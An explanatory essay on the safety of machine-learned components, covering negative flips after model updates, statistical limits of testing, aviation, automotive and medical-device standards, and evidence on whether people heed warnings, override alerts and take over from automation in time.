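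TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict* reproduces a decision that applied an earlier wording of these rules. According to the decision, an engineer who compromises her duties to the point of endangering the public does "grave damage" to the whole profession.

The IEEE, the main international association of electrical engineers, requires its members to promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tells computing professionals to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders don't act, it may be necessary to blow the whistle, although the ACM adds that careless reporting can also do harm. If developers cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, the ACM's code requires them to reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. This rule applies fairly directly to learned components.

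These codes are clearer about reporting a danger than about repairing it. If an engineer recommends a new keypad and the company adds a label instead, the engineer's next step under the NSPE rule depends on whether the labelled pump still endangers patients, and the code sets no threshold for that. The codes also do not bind the company itself, and many software developers belong to none of these organisations.

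### The missing number

In the mower example, the warning costs $38 if 10% of users ignore it and $56 if 20% do, compared with $40 for the redesign. Two people who agree about the value of safety and the importance of choice could still disagree about the mower because one expects 10% and the other 20%, and ethical argument can't settle which figure is right.

Answering the questions about consent also requires evidence. A developer can ask users to explain a notice to find out whether they understood it, and can test whether they are able to act in time. If the same few people always ignore the warning, training or a licence might keep them away from the product, but selecting better users will help much less if everyone forgets now and then.

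Calabresi and Hirschoff's reasoning suggests that developers should usually collect this evidence. A developer can study thousands of users and gather reports of near misses, while each user knows little beyond their own experience.

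## Why known failures of learned components are hard to remove

The lawnmower's maker could weigh a warning against a new housing because the housing was certain to stop the stones. The developer of a learned component rarely has a redesign that is certain to work. Retraining the component may not remove the known failure, and it may introduce new ones.

### No faulty part to replace

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses some people in bulky carnival costumes. Such detectors are usually neural networks, which compute their output from millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights to fit example images. Most weights affect how the network handles most images, and none is specific to costumes, so an engineer can't fix the detector by changing one part of it, as they could change one piece of an infusion pump's software to stop it from doubling digits.

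*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes such failures as a causal chain. For example, the training images include few people in costume, which leaves the network with a weakness. When someone in costume crosses the road, this weakness leads to a wrong output, and the car fails to brake if the rest of the system doesn't compensate. A developer can intervene at several points in this chain, but it contains no broken part comparable to a cracked valve.

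Aviation engineers have the same problem. They normally trace each piece of source code to a requirement, but SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard, notes that the design a machine learns is "not directly traceable to functional needs". In larger systems, the cause of a failure may also lie in how components interact. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective paper without new measurements, argues that AI system failures often arise from several models, tools and people together.

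The failing inputs are also hard to describe. "People in bulky costumes" is only a guess from a few examples, and the detector may find most people in costumes and miss some in ordinary coats. Burton points out that nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input, except in trivial applications. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify how far away the person may be, how much of them a parked car may hide, or how many misses in a row are tolerable.

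### What retraining breaks

The obvious repair is to retrain the detector on more pictures of costumes. This often works for the costumes, but it also changes weights that the detector uses for everyone else. The new model can then get cases wrong that the old one got right, which researchers call negative flips.

The best recent measurements come from language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive models with seven to nine billion weights each. The table shows the results of replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.

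| Test | Answers the old model got right | Of these, wrong after the update | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 1,245 | 365 (29%) | +2.1 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,196 | 31 (3%) | +3.1 points |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 3,437 | 180 (5%) | +7.5 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 125 | 15 (12%) | +1.2 points |
| MBPP (programming) | 296 | 40 (14%) | +2.8 points |

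On the multiple-choice test, the new model got 365 questions wrong that the old model had got right, and got about 428 right that the old model had got wrong. These changes largely cancel out in the average score. In the other four updates, 25% to 29% of the previously right answers on that test became wrong, and overall accuracy rose in three of them. In the worst case, 55% of the previously right answers on the harder mathematics test became wrong after an update to a Mistral model, while overall accuracy on that test rose by 1.8 points.

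The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the loss of real ability. The models had to answer without working through the questions, so some of the old right answers must have been lucky guesses, and the flips were concentrated among answers the old model had given with low confidence. The figures also come from general upgrades, and a small retraining aimed at one failure may break less. Still, losing 3% of previously correct cases would be serious in a pedestrian detector.

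Image classifiers and malware detectors have the same problem. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that updates to classifiers are most likely to cause negative flips, which are new errors on inputs the old model got right, when developers add new categories. Teaching the detector to recognise scooter riders could therefore make it worse at recognising pedestrians. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates why averages hide this. Two updates can have the same net effect on ten apps even though one breaks a single correct verdict and the other breaks three but repairs more wrong ones.

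*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several ways to reduce negative flips, such as training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining several models, or keeping the old model and choosing between the two models' answers case by case. One group began with a limit on the rate of negative flips, which could be set to zero, but then relaxed it into one training goal among others. A developer can also refuse to release an update that fails any case on a fixed list, but this protects only the listed cases.

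Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicted, across tasks and models, which answers an update had broken. On the multiple-choice test, they could use the new model's confidence to rank a broken answer as riskier than an intact one at least 82% of the time, if they already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which a developer wouldn't have in ordinary use, the figure fell to around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

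An update can also make a disclosure outdated. A driver who has learned that the detector handles costumes poorly may have to learn about a different weakness after the next update, and the developer may not know what that weakness is.

### What testing can prove

If a component fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large *n* that gives a simple rule:

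**upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure**

To show a rate below one in a million per hour, a developer therefore needs about three million hours without a failure, or about 4.7 million hours if one failure occurs. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would fly three million hours in one year. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, the limit for catastrophic failures in aviation, the same fleet would need 1,000 years without a failure.

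The rule assumes independent trials, which are hard to get. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces three million in about 28 hours, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so a day's drive doesn't prove an error rate of one in a million. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a study of software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Because images of the same runway are so alike, the researchers used different runways for training and validation, which left 1,458 validation images from five runways. If the software made no mistakes on them, counting each image as a trial would give an upper bound of 0.2% on its error rate. But if errors depend on some feature of the runway, there were only five trials and the bound is 45%.

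The trials must also resemble real use. Burton notes that nobody can fully determine how often each situation occurs on the road, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. For example, a detector tested mostly in November could rarely fail in trials and still be dangerous during carnival.

Retraining also restarts the count of hours, because the earlier hours were recorded with different model weights. The developer can recover some of them by running the old recordings through the new model. This works for checking whether the model detects a pedestrian, but less well for checking how the car behaves, because a car that braked earlier would have met a different situation a second later. If the developer has also trained the model on the recordings, they are no longer a fair test.

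### Measures short of a complete repair

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that cars cause when nothing has malfunctioned, either because the design can't handle a situation or because people misuse the car in foreseeable ways. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the detector reliably finds an adult crossing in daylight | Area 2: it often misses people in bulky costumes |
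| **Unknown** | Area 4: it would cope with a stilt walker, but nobody has tried | Area 3: it misses people carrying ladders, and nobody has noticed |

Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3). Each one they find becomes a known hazardous scenario (area 2), and they then take measures to make area 2 smaller. Neither area has to be empty at the end, but the developer must set a numerical criterion for acceptable risk and show that the remaining risk meets it.

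For a known unsafe scenario, the standard allows the developer to improve the system, restrict what it does, return control to the driver, or counter misuse, for instance with better information. The options are listed below, starting with the one that requires the least from the user, with automatic fallback as a separate option.

| Measure | For the pedestrian detector | What the driver has to do |
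|---|---|---|
| Improve the component | Retrain it, or add a radar | Nothing |
| Restrict the operating domain | Switch the function off in towns, or cap its speed | Do without the function there |
| Detect the problem and fall back | Slow down when camera and radar disagree | Put up with some needless braking |
| Hand over to a human | Sound an alert and return control | Take over in time |
| Inform | Mention costumes in the manual | Remember, notice and act without a prompt |

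A developer can restrict the domain without fully understanding a failure. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) allows for excluding ranges of inputs where the model behaves poorly or where there is too little data. This is straightforward for quantities like airspeed, but no instrument measures costumes, so the carmaker would have to exclude something broader, such as every street with pedestrians. The less precisely a developer can describe a failure, the more usefulness it has to give up to avoid it. Burton expects that many applications won't have a convincing safety argument without narrower conditions or less availability.

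A system needs an alternative component to fall back on. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one trial, stayed the same in another, and rose by 1.8 points, or about three programming problems, in a third. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but also replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones. For a network that processes camera images, radar is probably a better fallback than an older version of the same network, because it fails for different reasons.

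A handover works only if the system notices the problem and the person has time to respond. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 30 metres in about two seconds, so an alert about a pedestrian 30 metres ahead is nearly useless as a handover. An alert about fog a kilometre ahead might give the driver enough time.

### Noticing that the system has left its domain

Restrictions, fallbacks and handovers often depend on the system detecting that it is outside the conditions it was approved for. The helicopter weight estimator has to use a set of rules to mark its output as valid when the inputs are inside the domain and invalid otherwise. Such rules are easy to check for a few measured quantities but less useful for combinations, because each input can be within its normal range even though the training data never included the combination.

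Failures on camera images are even harder to exclude. A rule can rule out driving in rain, but the car then needs a way to detect rain, and the detector may itself be a learned component with edge cases.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) consider a hypothetical AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers and becomes unreliable near the edge of its operating domain. They suggest warning the controller near the edge, but acknowledge that it could be hard to detect. As an alternative, they suggest adding a safety margin by designing the system for a wider range of conditions than it is expected to meet. They also call validating operating domains an open research question, so a developer may not know whether the edge is in the right place.

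Even a good monitor can give many false alarms. Suppose a car spends 1% of its time outside its domain, and the monitor raises an alarm during 95% of that time and during 1% of normal driving. About half of its alarms would be false, and drivers might start to ignore them. Drivers would also get no alarm during the other 5% of the time outside the domain.

### What the standards and guidance require

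Most rules written specifically for learned components are recent, and several are unfinished. The EU's AI Act applies directly to medical devices but applies to cars and aircraft only through the rules for those sectors, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components in road vehicles. Developers have to analyse how the model's errors could lead to harm, choose measures inside or around the model, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the model in use. A known weakness can therefore remain in the model if the rest of the vehicle keeps the risk acceptable. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses when there isn't yet enough agreement for a full standard.

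The March 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, introduces "learning assurance", which means showing with adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required. The developer must define an operating domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. EASA also anticipates limits on how critical a system with a learned component may be. If too much risk still remains, the developer is expected to add protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup.

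In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggested questions for aviation authorities to ask developers, including what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover edge cases, and whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. The agency added that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. These questions are a better starting point than the FAA's all-or-nothing credit for crew action, although they are not yet requirements.

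None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) requested comments on a new version of the concept paper, which adds more kinds of AI and systems that work without a human present.

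ARP6983/ED-324, a joint aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, is the strictest of these texts about what a learned component may do. The August 2025 draft covers only components that finish learning before they enter service, and only up to development assurance level C, which normally corresponds to major failures. A component at that level can contribute to a more critical function if independent conventional equipment protects against its errors, but it can't perform the function alone.

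The draft allows a model to qualify with known faults, recorded in "Open Problem Reports", that the developer has not corrected by the time of approval. Human factors are outside the scope of the first issue, so it gives no method for deciding whether a crew could cope with one of those faults. SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The page gave the same date for a separate report on human factors. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), in the US transport department's repository, reports uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence.

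In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that the label describe the device's known limitations, even those too small to need a formal warning. For example, doctors should know if the training data included few patients with a rare form of a disease. The label is an addition to ordinary risk management, so it does not replace design measures.

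The agency's guidance on planned updates, finalised in December 2024, covers retraining. A manufacturer can get advance approval for specified changes to a model and for the tests that each new version must pass. If a version fails them, the manufacturer should not release it. Whether this catches negative flips depends on the tests. A test of average accuracy alone would have passed four of Sheng and Lu's five updates on the multiple-choice questions.

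### Whether to disclose the risk or withhold the task

A defect that nobody can remove could be treated as a residual risk, which the developer should disclose and the user may accept. ISO 14971 allows something similar for medical devices whose benefits outweigh their risks, and the Third Restatement of Torts excuses a design when no reasonable alternative would avoid the danger. People make mistakes too, so rejecting every component with a known failure could leave the task to a human who fails more often.

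But missing pedestrians is a residual risk only if the carmaker has also ruled out alternatives such as adding radar or lowering the top speed. A vague notice gives the driver little to act on. "May not detect all pedestrians" amounts to an instruction to watch the road constantly, and a driver who does that benefits less from the function.

Developers could instead conclude that a component with an irreparable defect shouldn't be given the task, which is roughly how the joint aviation standard treats the most critical functions. Nobody tests conventional flight software for three billion hours either, but certifiers accept it partly because engineers can review the code and trace it to requirements. Learned components lack that kind of evidence, so the standard's limit seems reasonable for now, though better methods of analysis could justify raising it.

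Demanding such evidence from a network is somewhat inconsistent, because the FAA gives full credit for pilots' actions without estimating how often pilots fail. Pilots, however, have a long service record, while a retrained network has to start a new one.

How much harm a defect does depends on the task, but both conclusions treat the defect as a property of the component. Suppose drivers fail to brake for one in 1,000 pedestrians who step in front of them, and the detector misses 5% of pedestrians. As an emergency backup, the detector could prevent up to 95% of those collisions, although fewer if darkness keeps both the driver and the camera from seeing the pedestrian. Disclosure is enough in this case because even a driver who never reads about the 5% is better off with the backup, provided that needless braking is rare and the backup doesn't make the driver careless.

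If the same detector is the only trigger for the brakes, the car hits one in 20 of these pedestrians. Telling the passengers about the defect wouldn't help, because they can't brake, so braking shouldn't depend on the detector alone.

The hard case is a car that drives itself while a person supervises. The driver then backs up the detector, and would have to catch 49 of every 50 pedestrians the detector misses just to match drivers who have no automation.

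## Experiments on whether people heed warnings and respond in time

A driver who supervises the pedestrian detector has a standing instruction to watch the road on every trip, and must also notice when the detector misses someone and brake within a second or two. People neglect a standing instruction because they never read it, forget it or find it a nuisance, whereas they respond badly to a sudden failure because they don't recognise it or run out of time.

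### From a warning to an action

Psychologists usually break compliance with a warning into stages. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter of an FDA guide to communicating risk, reproduces a widely used version by the psychologist Michael Wogalter. In his model, a person must notice the warning, pay attention to it long enough to take it in, understand and remember it, believe it, feel motivated to act, and then act.

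Suppose the label on a bottle of drain cleaner tells users to wear gloves. One buyer doesn't see the label, and another thinks the instruction applies only to large spills. A third has used the product for years without a burn and doesn't believe gloves are necessary. A fourth believes they are but has none in the house. Larger print might help the first buyer and clearer wording might help the second, but the fourth needs gloves included with the product.

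Wogalter and colleagues tested how much the effort of heeding a warning matters by putting a sign on a door saying it was broken and could cause injury. The sign had almost no effect unless there was another door a few feet away. Similarly, signs about eye injuries at racquetball courts led more players to wear goggles only when the goggles were right beside the court. So a developer who wants users to work around a defect should probably put as much thought into making the workaround easy as into wording the notice.

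### What the pooled studies found

Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997), in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, combined 15 studies covering 79 experimental conditions. On average, warnings made people behave more safely, but compliance varied widely and a few warnings had the opposite effect. Argo and Main (2004) analyzed 72 effects from 39 papers. They found that vivid warnings and warnings on the product itself got more attention, but none of the factors they examined affected how well people understood a warning.

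The largest of these analyses is in Purmehdi's doctoral thesis, *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016), whose first essay appeared in a journal as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017). The analysis covers 243 effects from 66 papers and about 33,000 participants. Purmehdi separated labels that tell people how to use a product safely, such as the one about gloves, from labels that urge them to use less of it or stop, such as those on cigarettes.

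The effects are correlations, on a scale where 0 means that the label made no difference and 1 that it decided everything.

| Stage | Safe-use labels | Labels urging people to cut down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgement | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Suppose that half of all users see a label and half of all users behave safely. A correlation of 0.39 then means that about 70% of those who saw the label behave safely, compared with 30% of those who didn't. At 0.18, the figures are 59% and 41%. In this example, nearly a third of the users who saw even the better kind of label would still behave unsafely.

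Purmehdi expected the effect to shrink from each stage to the next as people dropped out. For labels that urge people to cut down or stop, the effects did tend to shrink, although the effect on comprehension was larger than the effect on attention. Safe-use labels, however, affected behaviour more than judgement. Some people may put on gloves because the label says so, without thinking much about the danger. The stages are therefore a useful list of things that can go wrong, but people don't seem to need to go through every stage to follow a warning.

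Purmehdi explains the difference partly by how much people give up when they obey a warning. Someone can wear gloves and still clear the drain, but a smoker who obeys has to quit. The danger from a chemical is also immediate, while cancer is distant and uncertain. By this reasoning, the 737 MAX's anti-ice limit is fairly easy to accept, because the pilot can obey it and still complete the flight. Drivers give up more if they obey a notice not to use an assistance system in towns, because they lose the function there. They would probably still be more likely to obey than smokers are, because they aren't addicted.

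The average effect on behaviour across both kinds of label was 0.29, but Purmehdi put the plausible range for any single study at −0.30 to 0.88. A new label could make behaviour much safer, have no effect, or make it less safe. This spread strongly supports the ISO 14971 requirement that manufacturers verify their own safety information, because a good average result for other labels is little evidence that a particular one will work.

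Some ways of strengthening a label worked better than others. Advertising the warning before people encountered the product had an effect of 0.49, and the presence or influence of other people had an effect of 0.33, although these figures come from only six and five results respectively. Showing people the warning more often had a small effect that could have been due to chance. Eye-catching pictures had almost no effect unless they were also frightening.

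Evidence on how effort affects compliance is limited, and Purmehdi found only four suitable articles on the subject. Andrews summarises Argo and Main as finding that higher costs of compliance increased compliance, whereas the broken door experiment found the opposite. The door experiment seems more convincing because it varied effort directly and its result is more intuitive.

### Browser warnings in ordinary use

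Laboratory participants know they are being watched. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided this by measuring how people responded to website warnings in their own browsers. It covered 25.4 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, from users who had agreed to share data. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is private.

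| Warning | Firefox users who continued anyway | Chrome users who continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Between 77% and 93% of users heeded malware and phishing warnings, which were almost never false alarms. This is much better than computer users' reputation would suggest. Users ignored SSL warnings far more often. These warnings often appear because a website's owner has made a harmless configuration mistake. Some of those users may have judged correctly that there was no attack, but the data don't distinguish them from careless users.

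The gap between the two browsers on SSL warnings shows how much a compliance rate can depend on what researchers count. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. If someone left one suspicious site but visited another nine times, Firefox would record one of two warnings ignored, and Chrome would record nine of ten. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely, which removed warnings that users would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

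Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, who are probably more expert than average, continued past Firefox's phishing warning 35% of the time, compared with 9% of the time for Windows users. Experts may be better at spotting false alarms, or they may be more confident. A developer should not assume that a notice is enough for skilled users.

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The new version replaced technical terms with plain language, made the button for leaving the site bright blue, and put the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". This steered more users to the safe choice, raising the share of warnings heeded from 37% to 62%. But it did not explain the danger well, and in a survey with 7,537 responses, people still understood the new warning poorly.

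That is good enough when pressing the same button is always the safe choice. It is less useful when a defect requires judgement, because a person who doesn't understand the danger can't tell whether an unfamiliar situation involves it.

Browser warnings also have an advantage over most notices about defects, because they fill the screen when the user is deciding and stop the user from going further. With a manual, the user has to remember a line for months. Compliance with a manual is therefore likely to be lower than these figures if the effort and danger are similar.

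### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact. These alerts appear at the moment of decision, as browser warnings do, but their readers are trained professionals. Doctors still dismiss most of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 80%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) analyzed 16 articles and found a rate of 90%.

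Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that expert reviewers approved of 29% to 100% of overrides.

A better measure would be the share of valid alerts that doctors ignore, and two studies give enough detail for a rough estimate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors overrode 60% of them, and reviewers judged 32% of a sample of those overrides inappropriate. If all the accepted alerts were valid, doctors ignored about a third of valid alerts. In an outpatient system that issued alerts for fewer than 3% of prescriptions, doctors overrode only 39% of alerts, but reviewers found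 almost none of those overrides appropriate. By the same calculation, these doctors ignored 38% of valid alerts.

The comparison is crude, because the reviewers used different criteria and the Harvard sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Still, it suggests that there can be as much neglect when the override rate is low as when it is high. Reducing false alarms saves doctors time but doesn't guarantee that they will heed the remaining alerts.

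Frequent false alarms seem to cause some of the neglect. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) describes how they can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the ones that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift described themselves as less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than ten. That study relied on the nurses' own accounts at one point in time, so busier wards could explain part of the difference.

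Alerts can still be useful. The January article cites reductions in medication errors of up to 81% among hospital inpatients, and doctors accept more alerts when the software ranks them by severity. But only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed examined patient outcomes, so it is unclear how much harm the overrides cause.

### Pilots and familiar failures in unfamiliar form

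The evidence on sudden failures comes mostly from simulators. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises a 2013 study in which Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots responded to emergencies. These included an aerodynamic stall, in which the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training.

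When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not practised, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Casner explained that in ordinary drills people know "exactly what's coming and when", so they practise responding to an emergency but not recognising one. The pilots' first performance showed that they knew the procedures, but they couldn't reliably tell when to use them.

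Casner's team did not report checking whether the unfamiliar versions had surprised the pilots. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, designed an experiment to isolate surprise, which they distinguish from startle. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, which they have to make sense of before they can act. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden and intense, like a loud bang, so a slow, quiet failure can surprise a pilot without startling them.

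Twenty airline pilots were briefed on the standard stall recovery and practised eight recoveries in a simulator. They repeated the last one until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the aircraft's trim pushed the nose up.

In one condition, the researchers told the pilots that a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they told the pilots to expect a demonstration of a sensory illusion, and asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. Half the pilots did the surprise condition first. The researchers scored each recovery on four points, including whether the pilot began by pushing the nose down and whether they disengaged the automatic throttle before using the other controls.

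The pilots followed the procedure significantly less well when the stall surprised them. This is strong evidence that surprise matters, because the experiment compared each pilot's recoveries with and without surprise. The pilots had also practised the recovery shortly before, so forgetting can't explain much of the difference. However, the sickness rating made the pilots look away from their instruments, so distraction probably contributed. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of surprise, but the experiment is still realistic because pilots do look away from their instruments.

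In one scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, a study for the FAA, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on. Fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

People also take time to recognise unexpected failures. In Zheng, Lu and colleagues' *Test pilot and airline pilot differences*, airline pilots took an average of 43 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed readings, compared with the four seconds that manufacturers have often assumed in certification. However, a misleading instrument is harder to recognise than a clear alert.

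### Drivers taking over from automation

Researchers have run far more of these experiments with drivers than with pilots. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in which an automated car handed control back to the driver or the driver had to intervene. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and 550 metres in 20 seconds.

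Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet. Some of the variation therefore reflects the urgency of the situation rather than how fast drivers could act. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers under no time pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to take over.

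An average response time can hide drivers who respond too late. If 95 drivers take over in 2 seconds and five take 16 seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds, but a car that gives five seconds' warning would still leave five drivers in every 100 without enough time. Zhang and colleagues found that response times tended to vary more between drivers when the average was longer, so conditions that slow people down also make it harder to plan for the slowest drivers.

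For the pedestrian detector, the driver has to catch 49 of every 50 people it misses, so whether the design is acceptable depends on the slowest 2% of responses. Most takeover experiments alert the driver, but the detector can't give an alert for a pedestrian it has missed. The driver has to notice the pedestrian, realise that the car isn't braking, and then brake, so the 2.7-second average is probably too optimistic here.

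Taking over is also only the start of the response. A driver who has just retaken the wheel may not yet know what is in the next lane, and can steer into it.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why to expect such problems. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they understand well enough to specify, so the operator is left with the rest. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

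Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at the work it leaves to them, which is watching the process and handling the rare, hard cases. Manual skills decline without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Someone who has only been watching a process also needs time to work out its current state and what it is likely to do next, which someone controlling it would already know. And people can't keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

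Better automation can therefore require more training, because operators get less practice when failures are rare. If a system fails once in five years rather than every day, most of their practice has to come from training that the employer pays for, even though the system seems to need no help.

The experiments support parts of this argument. Casner's 747 pilots had trouble recognising emergencies they rarely met outside predictable drills, and drivers took over faster after they had done it once. But neither result shows that automation caused skills to decline. A 2014 study by Casner and other colleagues tested this more directly by having 16 airline pilots fly a simulated 747 with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track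 of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

So Bainbridge seems to have been more right about thinking than about hand control. This weakens the case for relying on users, because dealing with a defect usually begins with recognising it. It also suggests that a few extra hours of manual flying would be the wrong remedy if the pilots practised only steering.

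### What training achieves

Safety training improves workers' knowledge more than their behaviour. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, which pools 157 studies from many industries, reports an effect on learning of 1.18 standard deviations, meaning the average trained worker did better than about 88% of untrained workers. In *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, which covers 100 samples, training raised safety knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but participation in safety activities by only 0.25. The effect on compliance with safety rules was between the two. A developer who judges training by testing whether users know about a defect will therefore probably overestimate how much their behaviour has changed.

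Pilots can also learn to handle surprises better. Researchers in the Netherlands had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures in a simulated small twin-propeller aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it in almost the same form. The other ten practised the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and the side of the failure. At first, they had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

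All 20 pilots then took off from an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots who had trained with variety understood and handled the problem better, although they had been slower to identify failures during practice. But when the airspeed indicator failed in a separate test, the two groups did about equally well. Varied practice had helped with engine and rudder problems but not with surprises in general.

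This is especially encouraging for known defects, because a developer who knows what can fail can build varied exercises around it, and users don't need to be good at handling emergencies in general. Such exercises are less promising for a learned component whose developer can't describe its failures well enough to design them.

Even good exercises can have side effects. In another simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised letting each stall develop before recovering, while another 20 started from a paused simulation and had to recover at once. The first group were better at recognising a stall, but when a stall surprised them, they pushed the nose down less firmly and felt more time pressure than the second group.

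The record of US airlines may be the best evidence that training works outside the simulator. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* reports that no US airline accident since 2009 has been caused by a mismanaged stall, and it credits the FAA's stall training reforms. It notes some exceptions, including two incidents in 2012 and 2013 in which regional pilots pulled back on the controls during a stall but later recovered. The record can't all be due to the reforms, however. The FAA issued the new rules in 2013, and airlines had until early 2019 to train their pilots in recovering from full stalls, so much of that period came before the training was complete.

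### What simulators cannot show

People in a simulator know that they can't die and that something is likely to go wrong. Landman and colleagues had to invent an experiment on sensory illusions as a cover story to surprise their pilots. On an ordinary flight, a pilot may have gone years without a serious failure, and may be tired or talking to a colleague. These differences suggest that people respond better in simulators than they would on real flights.

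The browser studies suggest that experiments can also be biased in the other direction, overstating how often people ignore warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox SSL warning. The clickthrough rate for a similar warning in ordinary use was only 33%. In one of the laboratory studies, more than 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Drivers in a simulator may likewise take a risk that they would avoid on a real motorway.

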